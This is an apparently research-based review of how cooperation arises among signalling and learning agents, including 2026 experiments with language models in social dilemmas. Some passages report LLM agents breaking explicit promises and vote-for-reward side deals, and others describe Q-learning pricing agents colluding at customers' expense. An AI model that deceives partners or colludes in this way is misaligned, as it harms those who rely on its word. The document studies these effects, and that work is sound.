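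In a stag hunt, the same promise is self-committing, because a hunter who expects company does best by hunting the stag. Whether it is also self-signalling depends on the payoffs. In a version that Farrell and Rabin take from the game theorist Robert Aumann, a hunter after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. Such a hunter wants the other to hunt the stag even when he won't do so himself, so Aumann concluded that the promise was not credible. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would still help. They also note that people lie less than the theory predicts, and often play the prisoner's dilemma as if they wanted to cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them. Aumann's objection does not apply to the stag hunt described earlier, where a hare hunter gains nothing by lying because a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does.

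### When a cost keeps a signal honest

A signal can separate cooperators from defectors if cooperators lose less by sending it than they gain from being accepted, and defectors lose more than they gain. Making the signal burdensome to send is not enough by itself.

In a single donation game, being accepted by a partner that will cooperate is worth 2 to a cooperator and 3 to a defector. If sending the signal lowers every sender's payoff by 1, both types send it. If it lowers every sender's payoff by 2.5, only defectors send it, which is the opposite of what partners need. No uniform reduction works, because defectors gain more from acceptance. The signal would have to lower defectors' payoffs by more, say by 4 when it lowers cooperators' by 1.

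The economist Michael Spence used this idea to explain how education could signal ability even if it taught nothing useful. An able student finds a hard course easier than a less able one, so a course can be hard enough to deter the less able student but still be worthwhile for the able one. The biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar argument about animals, known as the handicap principle. He argued that a wasteful display such as a peacock's tail is reliable because a weak animal could not sustain it.

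An entry fee that is the same for everyone can screen out defectors if cooperators gain more from being accepted. Over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, a cooperator earns 20 and a defector only 3, so a fee of 10 would keep defectors out. With a partner that cooperates unconditionally, the cooperator still earns 20 but the defector earns 30, so any fee that deters defectors also deters cooperators. An agent that treats everyone alike after accepting them therefore makes it harder to screen them beforehand.

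Signals can stay honest even if honest senders lose nothing by sending them, as long as lying leaves the sender worse off. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) constructed equilibria of this kind for two standard models of animal signalling, even though the animals' interests conflicted. For example, if a defector gains 3 from a false signal but can expect to lose 4 afterwards, it does better not to lie, while cooperators can signal without losing anything. A reputation can work in a similar way, since a defector can build a record of cooperation only by cooperating.

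### Secret handshakes and mimics

Cooperators could also try to recognise each other by an arbitrary mark, which biologists call a tag. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) considered populations stuck in a stable but inefficient outcome, such as everyone hunting hares. A mutant appears with a signal, later called the secret handshake, that doesn't reduce its payoff. It plays the inefficient strategy against anyone who doesn't signal and the better one against anyone who does. Mutants lose nothing against the rest of the population and earn more with each other, so they spread.

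In a stag hunt, the new outcome is stable because a hunter that gives the handshake and then hunts hares earns less than one that hunts stags. In the donation game, however, a mimic that gives the handshake and then defects earns more than a genuine handshaker. Let h be the share of genuine handshakers in a population and m the share of mimics. Everyone else defects without signalling. On average, a handshaker earns 2h − m per game, a mimic 3h and a plain defector 0. Mimics always earn more than handshakers, so they multiply. Once fewer than a third of those who give the handshake are genuine, handshakers earn less than plain defectors. The threshold is the same as in the Bayes example because a handshaker also gains 2 or loses 1.

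In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated this contest with a single signal that did not reduce the sender's payoff. Each of 2,500 agents either signalled or stayed silent, then chose whether to cooperate with signallers and with silent partners. This made eight possible strategies, including the handshake and the mimic. Agents whose signals and actions were not all consistent with each other had a small amount deducted from their payoffs for reasoning. When any agent could meet any other, cooperation failed completely unless agents sometimes tried strategies at random, and even then it rose only slightly. The failure was not due to an unusually harsh dilemma, since the benefit of cooperation was more than four times what the cooperator gave up.

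Talk did help when agents met only their neighbours on a network, where cooperators could form clusters. Cooperation was highest when about one update in a thousand was random. Random updates broke up groups of defectors and let clusters of cooperators form again, but too high a rate made behaviour nearly random.

A population with many possible signals may be able to replace those that mimics have made unreliable. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) gave 1,800 simulated agents a choice of 100 signals. Each signal had a fixed cost of up to 0.5, the same for all agents, and no meaning at the start. Each agent inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a list of the signals that would make it cooperate. Agents met in random pairs for a single game, and those that earned more left more offspring.

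In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but remained less common than defection, and the most common outcome was for one player to cooperate and the other to defect. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer that the other clear it but would rather clear it alone than stay stuck. The results there were similar. In the stag hunt, almost everyone cooperated.

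Mimicry explains the difference. When a signal began to attract cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game, agents that sent it and then defected also spread, until agents no longer gained by responding to it. Other signals then took its place. In the stag hunt, no agent gained by sending a successful signal and then defecting, and the population settled on a few signals that took little from the sender's payoff.

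How common a signal became depended more on its net payoff, the cooperation it attracted minus its cost, than on the cost alone. The cost could not have kept defectors out, since it was the same for everyone. But while a signal was new, its few senders were often relatives that also responded to it by cooperating. When Abolhasani and colleagues replaced the simulation with equations that ignored such correlations, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma disappeared. Having new signals to switch to may also explain why cooperation survived in their well-mixed population but not in that of Song and colleagues, whose agents had only one signal. Placing the agents on a grid, where relatives stay close together, increased cooperation further.

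### When one agent sends the signal to everyone

A signal can identify cooperators perfectly and still fail to show a partner that it has been chosen. Suppose an honest agent has time to work with two of ten possible partners. If it writes "I want to work with you" only to those two, each knows it has been chosen. If it writes to all ten, each still has a 2 in 10 chance, the same as before the message. Suppose also that a partner loses 1 by keeping time free and gains 2 if the work goes ahead. It should then keep time free only if its chance of being chosen is above 1/2. After a message to all ten, no partner keeps time free, so the agent finds no one ready to work with it, even though it was honest about its willingness to cooperate.

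For the same reason, an unconditional cooperator's help gives its partners no information about how it regards their behaviour.

Sending a signal to everyone can also put off partners that the agent will need later. *Evolution of Cooperation via Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) compares overt signals, which anyone can understand, with covert ones, which only people similar to the sender understand. Its examples of covert signals include jokes that depend on shared knowledge and political phrases with a special meaning for some listeners. In the model, everyone is willing to cooperate, but similar people work together better. Listeners come to like a sender they recognize as similar and dislike one they recognize as different. Those who miss the signal stay neutral.

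Working with someone who dislikes the sender pays 0, and working with a neutral but dissimilar partner pays 1. Similarity adds α, and being liked adds a further β. Let s be the chance that two people are similar, and γ the chance that a similar listener understands a covert signal, relative to an overt one. If people must work with whoever is at hand, covert signalling does better when

(1 − s)/s > β(1 − γ).

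The left side is the odds of meeting a dissimilar partner, whom an overt signal would alienate. The right side is the benefit lost when a similar listener misses a covert signal. Suppose 30% of people are similar, similar listeners catch every overt signal but only half of covert ones, and α = β = 1. An overt signaller then averages 0.9 and a covert signaller 1.45. If 80% of people were similar instead, the left side would be 0.25 and the right side 0.5, so overt signalling would do better.

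Overt signals have a further advantage when people can choose among several partners, because they help senders find partners who like them and avoid those who don't. When there are very many partners to choose from, both kinds of signaller find one who likes them anyway, so which kind does better again depends on the occasions when they have no choice.

The model shows that even cooperators can have reasons not to broadcast, but it leaves out defectors, so it does not show that covert signals keep mimics away. A covert signal avoids the problem with the message to all ten partners, because understanding it is evidence that the listener belongs to the intended audience.

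### Signals between language models

Language models can send messages in ordinary language and read any information the experimenter gives them about a partner. Three studies from 2026 tested whether such signals affect cooperation, and each found effects that depended only partly on what the signals meant.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to their partner, then had them play a single prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, eight of the nine defected almost every time. With one, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached about 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, when it did so 70% of the time, but never at the highest scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

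The models that cooperated often treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice. Cooperating is then the better choice above some level of similarity, which was 50% in this game by the study's calculation. Hamilton's rule describes a similar threshold for cooperation among relatives. The reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice does not cause its partner's choice. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker, so it defected even when told its partner was identical.

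A similarity score is useful only if it helps predict how the partner will play. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the scores came from coin tosses or dice rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Three of the original nine models, including Grok 4.20, cooperated more when told that a score existed but was unavailable. For these models, the score could be just what the study calls a "persuasive label".

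Scores based on the models' real answers were also a poor way to identify defectors. On three of the four tests used to compare the models, every pair was at least 62% similar, which was usually enough to produce cooperation. Yet one of the five models, GPT 5.4 mini, had defected at every score in the first experiment, and its partners could not learn this from a high score that nearly every pair received. On the fourth test, a set of very hard academic questions, the models' answers differed so much that they almost always defected. But when the models judged their own similarity from each other's answers and explanations, they gave high scores even on this test.

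*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) examined messages with no agreed meaning. Pairs of agents running on the same model exchanged ten numbers each before playing one of four games, with prompts that made each agent cooperative or selfish. All four models tested relied on a small set of numbers, often taken from the game's payoffs. In one-shot games, the receiver's choice was related to the message in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and prompts. When the researchers replaced the messages with random numbers from a computer program, they found no such relation in 53 combinations. But when they asked the models to write random numbers, without telling them to communicate, the relation appeared in 23 of 57. Receivers therefore reacted to patterns in the models' numbers whether or not the models had been told to communicate.

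These reactions did not amount to a shared language. In 18 of 50 stag hunts between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent repeated the number 4, its payoff if both hunted the stag, and the selfish agent repeated 3, the payoff for hunting alone. The cooperative agent then hunted the stag in nine of those games and defected in the other nine. With this game's payoffs, an agent should hunt the stag only if its partner is more than 2/3 likely to do the same, and a message followed by cooperation half the time falls short of that threshold.

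Ordinary language did not have a consistent effect either. It raised cooperation between selfish GPT-4o agents in a single prisoner's dilemma from 0% to 14%. Selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 33% of the time after communicating in ordinary language, compared with an average of 74% in the other conditions. Each agent kept its assigned personality and knew nothing about its partner's, so these results may reflect how a model plays a role as much as how it uses messages.

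Promises are easier to check, because an experimenter can compare them with what the agent does. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.32 to every member. In groups of a single model, with no manager to punish anyone, agents contributed something in 59% of choices on average without messages and 92% with public messages. Grok 3's rate rose from 4.5% to 95% when agents could send both public and private messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already contributed every time, but public messages raised its average contribution from 10 tokens to 20.

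Theory predicts no such effect in a single round, where a promise to contribute is neither self-signalling nor self-committing. But over 20 rounds, agents can stop contributing if others do, so a promise can help willing contributors coordinate. Messages had much less effect on Qwen Plus, which never contributed without them and reached only 62% with both kinds. Across the experiments, Qwen broke 13.3% of its explicit promises to contribute a specific amount, about ten times the rate of any other model.

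Public messages worked better than private ones. With private messages alone, agents contributed something in only 70% of choices, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less often than with no messages at all. This is consistent with the argument against signalling to everyone, because a contributor in a public goods game does not choose who benefits, so nobody needs to know that it has been singled out. It helps, though, for everyone to know what everyone else has promised. Private messages were mostly useful for side deals, which agents often broke. In later experiments where groups elected a manager, agents offered each other votes in return for rewards, and both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

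Making lies easier to punish had a modest effect. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 never gave much less than they had said they would. When punishment was anonymous, they gave much less than stated in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of messages, respectively. Qwen's rate was about 21% either way. The researchers ran each set-up only five times and did not estimate how much results varied between runs, so differences of two or three percentage points may be due to chance. Their measure of cooperation also counts a contribution of one token the same as one of twenty, so the increase from 59% to 92% looks closer to full cooperation than it was.

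## How can an agent learn to cooperate only with those who return it?

When signals are unreliable, an agent can still judge a partner by how it plays. If the agent can't switch partners, it can only choose how to respond. Tit-for-tat works well in simple games defined by a payoff table, but learning agents seldom find it on their own, and in games without an explicit option to cooperate, it isn't obvious what they should copy.

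### Why independent learners settle on defection

Independent learners each use a method designed for a single agent, so they treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment. In a repeated donation game, an agent that takes its partner's rate of cooperation as fixed has no more reason to cooperate than it would with a partner that always cooperates or always defects. It therefore gains by lowering both p and q, its probabilities of cooperating after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects, until it never cooperates. Responding to the partner's moves could benefit the agent only by changing how often the partner cooperates, and the agent does not account for that effect.

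If a partner reacts only to the agent's last move, independent learning pushes the agent towards always cooperating or always defecting, and never towards tit-for-tat. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and q after the agent defects. If the pair plays another round with probability 0.9, the agent gains by cooperating only when the partner's responsiveness, p − q, is above about 0.37. When p and q start at random between 0 and 1, that happens about one time in five. Even then, the agent gains as much by cooperating after the partner defects as after the partner cooperates, so its best reply is to cooperate always.

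In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran 50 pairs of independent learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 per round and mutual defection gave −2. The learners averaged −1.98, close to the mutual defection payoff. Piche and colleagues found that independently trained language models also converged on greedy play in every social dilemma tested.

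However, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two Q-learners can learn a strategy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects. The learners remember one round and share a single table of estimates, with optimistic initial values for cooperating.

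At first both agents defect, and their estimate of the value of defecting falls towards the true value. Once it drops below their untested estimate for cooperating, both try cooperating at the same time, because they share one table of estimates. For a while they return to defecting after each success, until their estimate for defecting at that point falls too. With b = 3 and c = 1, they stop returning to defection only if γ, the weight on future reward, is above 1/2. An agent with its own table might cooperate while its partner defects, earn −1 and give up on cooperating.

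Pavlov also discriminates poorly. It cooperates with an unconditional defector every second round, because it returns to cooperation after each mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues were mainly worried about pricing software, where sellers that learn to cooperate keep prices high at their customers' expense.

### Building tit-for-tat from two learned policies

In Coins, where two players collect coins on a grid, no single step counts as cooperation or defection. The responsive agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich built in 2017 therefore switches between two learned policies, one cooperative and one selfish. It starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner gains by departing from that policy. When the partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, the agent simulates many continuations of the game. Half begin with the partner's actual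 move and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The agent adds the difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves to the total.

Once the account passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for k turns, enough to make the partner lose more than a chosen multiple of what it gained. In the donation game, the partner gains 1 by defecting once and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, compared with mutual cooperation. One round of punishment therefore outweighs the gain, and two rounds make the partner lose more than three times what it gained. A high threshold allows for errors in the simulations but leaves small gains from defection unpunished. A high multiple deters defection more strongly but does more damage when the agent punishes a cooperator by mistake.

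Judging the partner by results was essential. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that defected for the rest of the game once its partner made a move that its own cooperative policy would not have made. Two of these agents scored 2 each in Coins, the same as two defectors, because there are many equally cooperative ways to move around a grid and the agents mistook unfamiliar ones for defection. Two of the responsive agents, which judged by results, scored 63 each, close to the 68 of two unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, the responsive agent scored 16 points less than a second defector would have, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 less.

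Unlike tit-for-tat, this agent returns to cooperation after k turns even if the partner has defected throughout, so a persistent defector can exploit it again after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment longer than the last. The agent also has to know its partner's rewards and be able to simulate the game. Foerster and colleagues objected that the designers had written the reciprocity into the agent by hand, and wanted it to emerge from agents that pursued only their own reward.

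### Taking the partner's learning into account

Their method, called LOLA after the title of the paper, changes what the agent maximises. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the agent's and the partner's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An independent learner raises V₁ with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA agent raises the value V₁ will have after the partner's next learning step, which it assumes to be η∇₂V₂, a step of size η in the direction that raises the partner's payoff fastest. With α as the agent's own step size, the update is

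new θ₁ = θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Without the last term, this is independent learning. The last term multiplies how much the agent gains when the partner's policy changes by how the agent's own policy alters the direction in which the partner learns.

In the donation game, suppose the agent has p = q = 0.5 and the partner cooperates in half the rounds. The independent part of the update lowers p and q by 0.5α each. But the partner gains more from cooperating when p is higher and less when q is higher. Because the partner's cooperation is worth 3 to the agent, the extra term adds 9αη to p and subtracts 9αη from q. If η is 0.1, p rises by 0.4α overall and q falls by 1.4α. The agent becomes more responsive even though its partner is not yet more likely to cooperate. Once p − q exceeds 1/3, the partner's own learning makes it more likely to cooperate.

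In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the policies that LOLA agents learned against each other were consistent with tit-for-tat, compared with 20.8% for independent learners. LOLA agents averaged a payoff of −1.06 per round when they calculated their updates exactly, and −1.17 when they estimated them from samples of play. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner, with the following payoffs for the agent.

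| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent learns independently** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **Agent uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever method its partner uses. A more elaborate version, which assumes the partner also uses LOLA, brought no further gain. It earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA agents each earned together.

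These results depended on access to the partner's parameters, which a competitor would be unlikely to provide. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had this access. When they had to infer the partner's policy from its moves, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected of an agent that takes every coin.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists other weaknesses of LOLA: it needs to know the partner's learning rule, its estimates of the second derivatives are noisy, and its horizon is only one learning step. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes it can steer a naive partner without having to adapt to being steered itself.

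### From extortion to cooperation

An agent can steer its partner into cooperating and still take the larger share of the gains, which game theorists call extortion. The partner does better by cooperating whenever the agent's responsiveness exceeds 1/3, so the agent has no selfish reason to return every favour. With p = 0.6 and q = 0, a partner that always cooperates earns 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 per round, compared with 0 if it always defects. The agent earns 2.4, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

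Learning agents do discover how to reciprocate cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes M-FOS, a 2022 method that treats each whole game as one move in a longer game of influencing the partner's learning. Even against a learner that could see M-FOS's next policy and work out a near-best reply, M-FOS averaged −0.71 per round, better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. It defected in response to defection and usually, but not always, cooperated in response to cooperation. When two M-FOS agents played each other, they cooperated.

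Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explained why extortion can turn into cooperation. They distinguished naive learners, which see only the current game and update their policies after every batch of games, from learning-aware agents, which remember a long series of games and can observe how their partners change. Learning-aware agents extorted naive ones, even when they started as unconditional defectors. When two extorters then learned against each other, they ended up cooperating.

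The example above suggests why. If both agents have p = 0.6 and q = 0, each gains by cooperating more, because the other's extortion rewards cooperation. In mixed groups, naive partners give an agent a reason to leave mutual defection and extort them, while learning-aware partners move it from extortion to cooperation. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection, since none of them could watch a partner learn.

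Meulemans and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the partner, which is also trying to extort, so both pressures are present. If it looks many steps ahead, the resemblance disappears and both agents end up with low payoffs. When the researchers trained a new naive learner against one of these policies, the policy extorted it, so the agents had learned to extort even though their play against each other looked like ordinary defection.

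The COALA-PG algorithm needs neither the partner's parameters nor second derivatives. A naive partner learns from a batch of, say, 100 parallel games, so one action in one game has only a small effect on what the partner learns, but the updated partner then plays all of the next 100 games. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with later rewards from every game in the batch. Rules that count only rewards from the game in which the action occurred give too much weight to the current game and too little to the partner's learning.

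The researchers trained the same neural network with COALA-PG, with the M-FOS rule and with a version of COALA-PG that ignored the batch. In mixed groups playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, only agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other. They also extorted naive partners, and they had to infer whether a partner was naive from how it played.

Agents trained with COALA-PG also did well in a less abstract game, in which two players pick apples that grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river, and can freeze each other for a few turns. When playing each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained with the other methods. Their naive partners did more than their share of the cleaning, but still earned more than when paired with agents trained with the other methods. Each comparison used only five training runs.

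Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed most of this machinery in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents were sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything so far, and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a random fixed strategy, without being told which. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When they met only other learners, or were told which partner they had, they learned to defect.

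Because its partners varied, an agent had to work out during each game whom it faced and adapt. An agent that adapts can be extorted, which Weis and colleagues confirmed by stopping one agent's training and training another against it. Two of the resulting extorters then moved towards cooperation as they learned together. If a label tells an agent whom it faces, it does not need to adapt within the game, so the other player loses the chance to influence it. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to work with language models because these also adapt to what is in their context, but they tested it only with small networks in this one game.

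*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simpler successor to LOLA. It changes the learning rule so that an agent whose interaction has gone well so far becomes more likely to take actions that also benefit its partner. If the interaction has gone badly, the adjustment works against the partner's interests. The effect resembles tit-for-tat, except that the agent responds to the reward it has received rather than to moves labelled "cooperate" or "defect". Piche and colleagues successfully used this method to train their responsive language model.

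### Why no learner can succeed with every partner

All of these methods assume something about how the partner learns. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. This is easy to see if partners may hold grudges. One partner might forever punish anyone who opens with A, and another anyone who opens with B, so no opening suits both. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore considered only forgiving partners, with whom an agent that commits to one action gets the same long-run average payoff whatever happened before.

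The game has no conflict of interest at all. Two players each choose one of N numbers, and the agent earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The theorem states that for every learning algorithm and every small ε > 0, there is a forgiving partner against which the algorithm's long-run average falls short of the best fixed choice by at least

½((N − 2)/N − ε)².

With ten numbers the guaranteed shortfall can come as close as desired to 0.32, and with very many numbers to 0.5.

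For the proof, suppose that the algorithm always eventually settles on one number. The partner chooses at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. There must be some number on which the agent settles with probability at most 1/N. The partner then rewards only that number, by repeating it whenever the agent has just chosen it. The agent could have earned 1 per round by choosing that number, but it has probably settled on another and earns 1/N.

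If the algorithm never stops switching, the partner works out how long the agent is likely to stay with its current number, plays at random for longer than that, and then starts to match. Every number would earn 1 in the long run if the agent stuck with it, but the agent nearly always switches too soon to learn this. An algorithm that might either stop switching or continue forever does somewhat better, and the formula gives the smallest shortfall it can guarantee.

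The proof constructs a partner to defeat one particular algorithm, so the theorem does not imply that learners must fail with ordinary partners. If the algorithm might either settle or keep switching, it may even be impossible to write a program that plays the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed with every computable forgiving partner.

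Agents might do better if they could watch how a population plays before joining it. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, studied populations whose members are rational in two ways. Each member does nearly as well as if it had always played the single action that would have done best against its partner's moves. When two members play each other, they also do about as well as they would in some equilibrium of the one-round game for which no other equilibrium is better for both.

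Even this is not enough for a newcomer with no observations, because members may recognise each other by an opening sequence of moves. Two actions and an opening of five rounds give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible joint openings. If all are equally likely and a newcomer has seen half of them, it still fails to pass as a member about 48% of the time.

The newcomer only has to imitate the opening of a game, though. It can copy members until it reaches a good joint pattern of play, then commit to a strategy to which the partner's best reply leaves the partner at least as well off. The number of observations it needs grows exponentially with the length of the opening, but not with the length of the game.

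The guarantee helps agents coordinate, but it does not help them overcome the temptation to defect in a social dilemma. It uses the equilibria of a single round, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual defection. A population of defectors would therefore qualify, and a newcomer that learned to defect too would count as a success.

### When reciprocators disagree about what is fair

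Two agents that both want to reciprocate can still fail to cooperate if they have different ideas of what cooperation is. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) used a game in which two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1, and if both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

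Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. If the players decide by tossing a coin that both can see, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. Maximizing that product is another well-known standard of fairness. Each choice has a reasonable principle behind it, and neither player gains by going to a different concert from the other.

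*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives average payoffs for a repeated version of the game, over 40 pairings of each kind. The tit-for-tat agents are built like those of Lerer and Peysakhovich, except that the cooperative policy can be designed for equal payoffs instead of the highest total.

| Pair of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
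|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Learned tit-for-tat, both aiming at the highest total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Learned tit-for-tat, both aiming at equality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Learned tit-for-tat, one aiming at each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In a game where players choose which concert to attend, LOLA agents trained in separate runs earned about half as much as agents trained together, because different runs had settled on different concerts. Separately trained LOLA agents cooperated without difficulty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. Tests therefore miss this kind of failure if agents meet only the partners they trained with or play only prisoner's dilemmas. Negotiating agents that companies train separately could fail in the same way.

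Reciprocity can make the disagreement worse. In a version of Coins where the best joint strategy favours one player, an agent that cared about equality sometimes took an extra coin to even out the rewards. The tit-for-tat agent classified some of these moves as defection and punished them.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that accepts several standards of fairness. Before punishing, it checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another standard on its list. If so, it randomly picks from the list again. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. In the concert game, such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists shared no standards.

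But a partner can take advantage of a long list. If player 1 accepts either standard and player 2 accepts only equality, they end up at Stravinsky, and player 1 gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get at Bach. Each player therefore has a reason to shorten its list to the standard it prefers, and if both do, they get nothing.

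## Does letting agents choose or leave their partners produce cooperation?

Tit-for-tat players respond to a defector by defecting in return. Agents that can move can instead leave the defector and look for another partner. This is a form of partner selection, which is any arrangement that lets agents choose, refuse or leave their partners. In many experiments, partner selection has led selfish learners to cooperate most of the time when they would otherwise have learned to defect. It works less well when an agent that loses a partner can easily find another just as good, or when agents know too little about each other to choose well.

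### Leaving a bad partner

In the simplest arrangement, agents play in pairs, and either partner can end the pairing after any round. Agents without a partner enter a pool and get a new one at random. An agent that reacts only to its partner's last move can follow one of four rules.

| Rule | If the partner cooperated | If the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | Stay | Leave |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | Leave | Stay |
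| Always stay | Stay | Stay |
| Always switch | Leave | Leave |

Some papers define Out-for-Tat as a rule for the pair, under which partners stay together only if both cooperated. This is equivalent to defining the rule for each agent when both partners follow it, since either can end the pairing.

Out-for-Tat lowers defectors' payoffs even though nobody punishes them. For example, suppose a large population plays the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where half the agents always cooperate, half always defect, and all follow Out-for-Tat. When two cooperators meet, they stay together and never return to the pool. Everyone else returns, so cooperators' share of the pool falls from 1/2 in the first round to 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and 1/(n + 1) in round n. A defector therefore averages 3/(n + 1) in round n. A cooperator averages 2 − 3/(n + 1), which rises as more cooperators find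 lasting partners.

| Round | Average cooperator | Average defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| Total over ten rounds | 13.9 | 6.1 |

If all agents always stayed or always switched, cooperators would average 5 over ten rounds and defectors 15. Under Out-for-Tat, a defector still gains 3 from each cooperator it meets, but it meets fewer and fewer of them.

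The result depends on cooperators becoming scarce in the pool, which may not happen if many pairings end for reasons other than defection or if new cooperators keep arriving. A defector that gets a new partner every round averages 3f, where f is the share of cooperators in the pool, while two cooperators who stay together earn 2 each. When f is above 2/3, the defector earns more than they do, even if every partner leaves after one round. If everyone in the pool defects, a cooperator gains nothing by leaving a defector, because its next partner will also defect.

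### Can agents learn when to leave?

Earlier models assumed that agents follow Out-for-Tat. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, let 20 Q-learning agents learn when to leave a partner and when to cooperate. Each training episode had 20 rounds. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Agents knew only their current partner's last move, which a new partner had made against a different agent.

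After 100,000 episodes, nearly 80% of agents cooperated, and in longer runs the figure settled at around 85%. When agents got a random partner every round, they quickly learned to defect.

The agents learned when to leave before they learned to cooperate. During the first 500 episodes, they learned to defect and changed partners most of the time. By episode 3,000, some had found that staying with a cooperator benefited them. Out-for-Tat then became the most common rule, followed by always staying. Many agents learned to play tit-for-tat or to cooperate unconditionally only after that.

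Leung and Turrini argue that Out-for-Tat is much easier to learn than tit-for-tat because even defectors benefit from keeping a cooperative partner. Cooperators then find each other and stay together, which gives other agents a reason to cooperate. When the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation grew faster but ended at a similar level, above 80%.

When a defector changed partners in this experiment, its new partner knew its last move. Without that information, an agent can defect, leave, and start again with a partner that knows nothing about it. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same payoffs and number of agents, but gave agents no information about a new partner. Agents could learn one rule for the first round with a partner and another for later rounds.

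The agents learned to defect against every new partner. Most then stayed for a second round whatever the partner had done. From that round on, they played tit-for-tat or cooperated unconditionally, and often left partners that defected. Cooperation reached about 75%, but only after 5 million episodes. Some agents learned reverse Out-for-Tat for the first round, so they left any partner they had just exploited, before it could retaliate.

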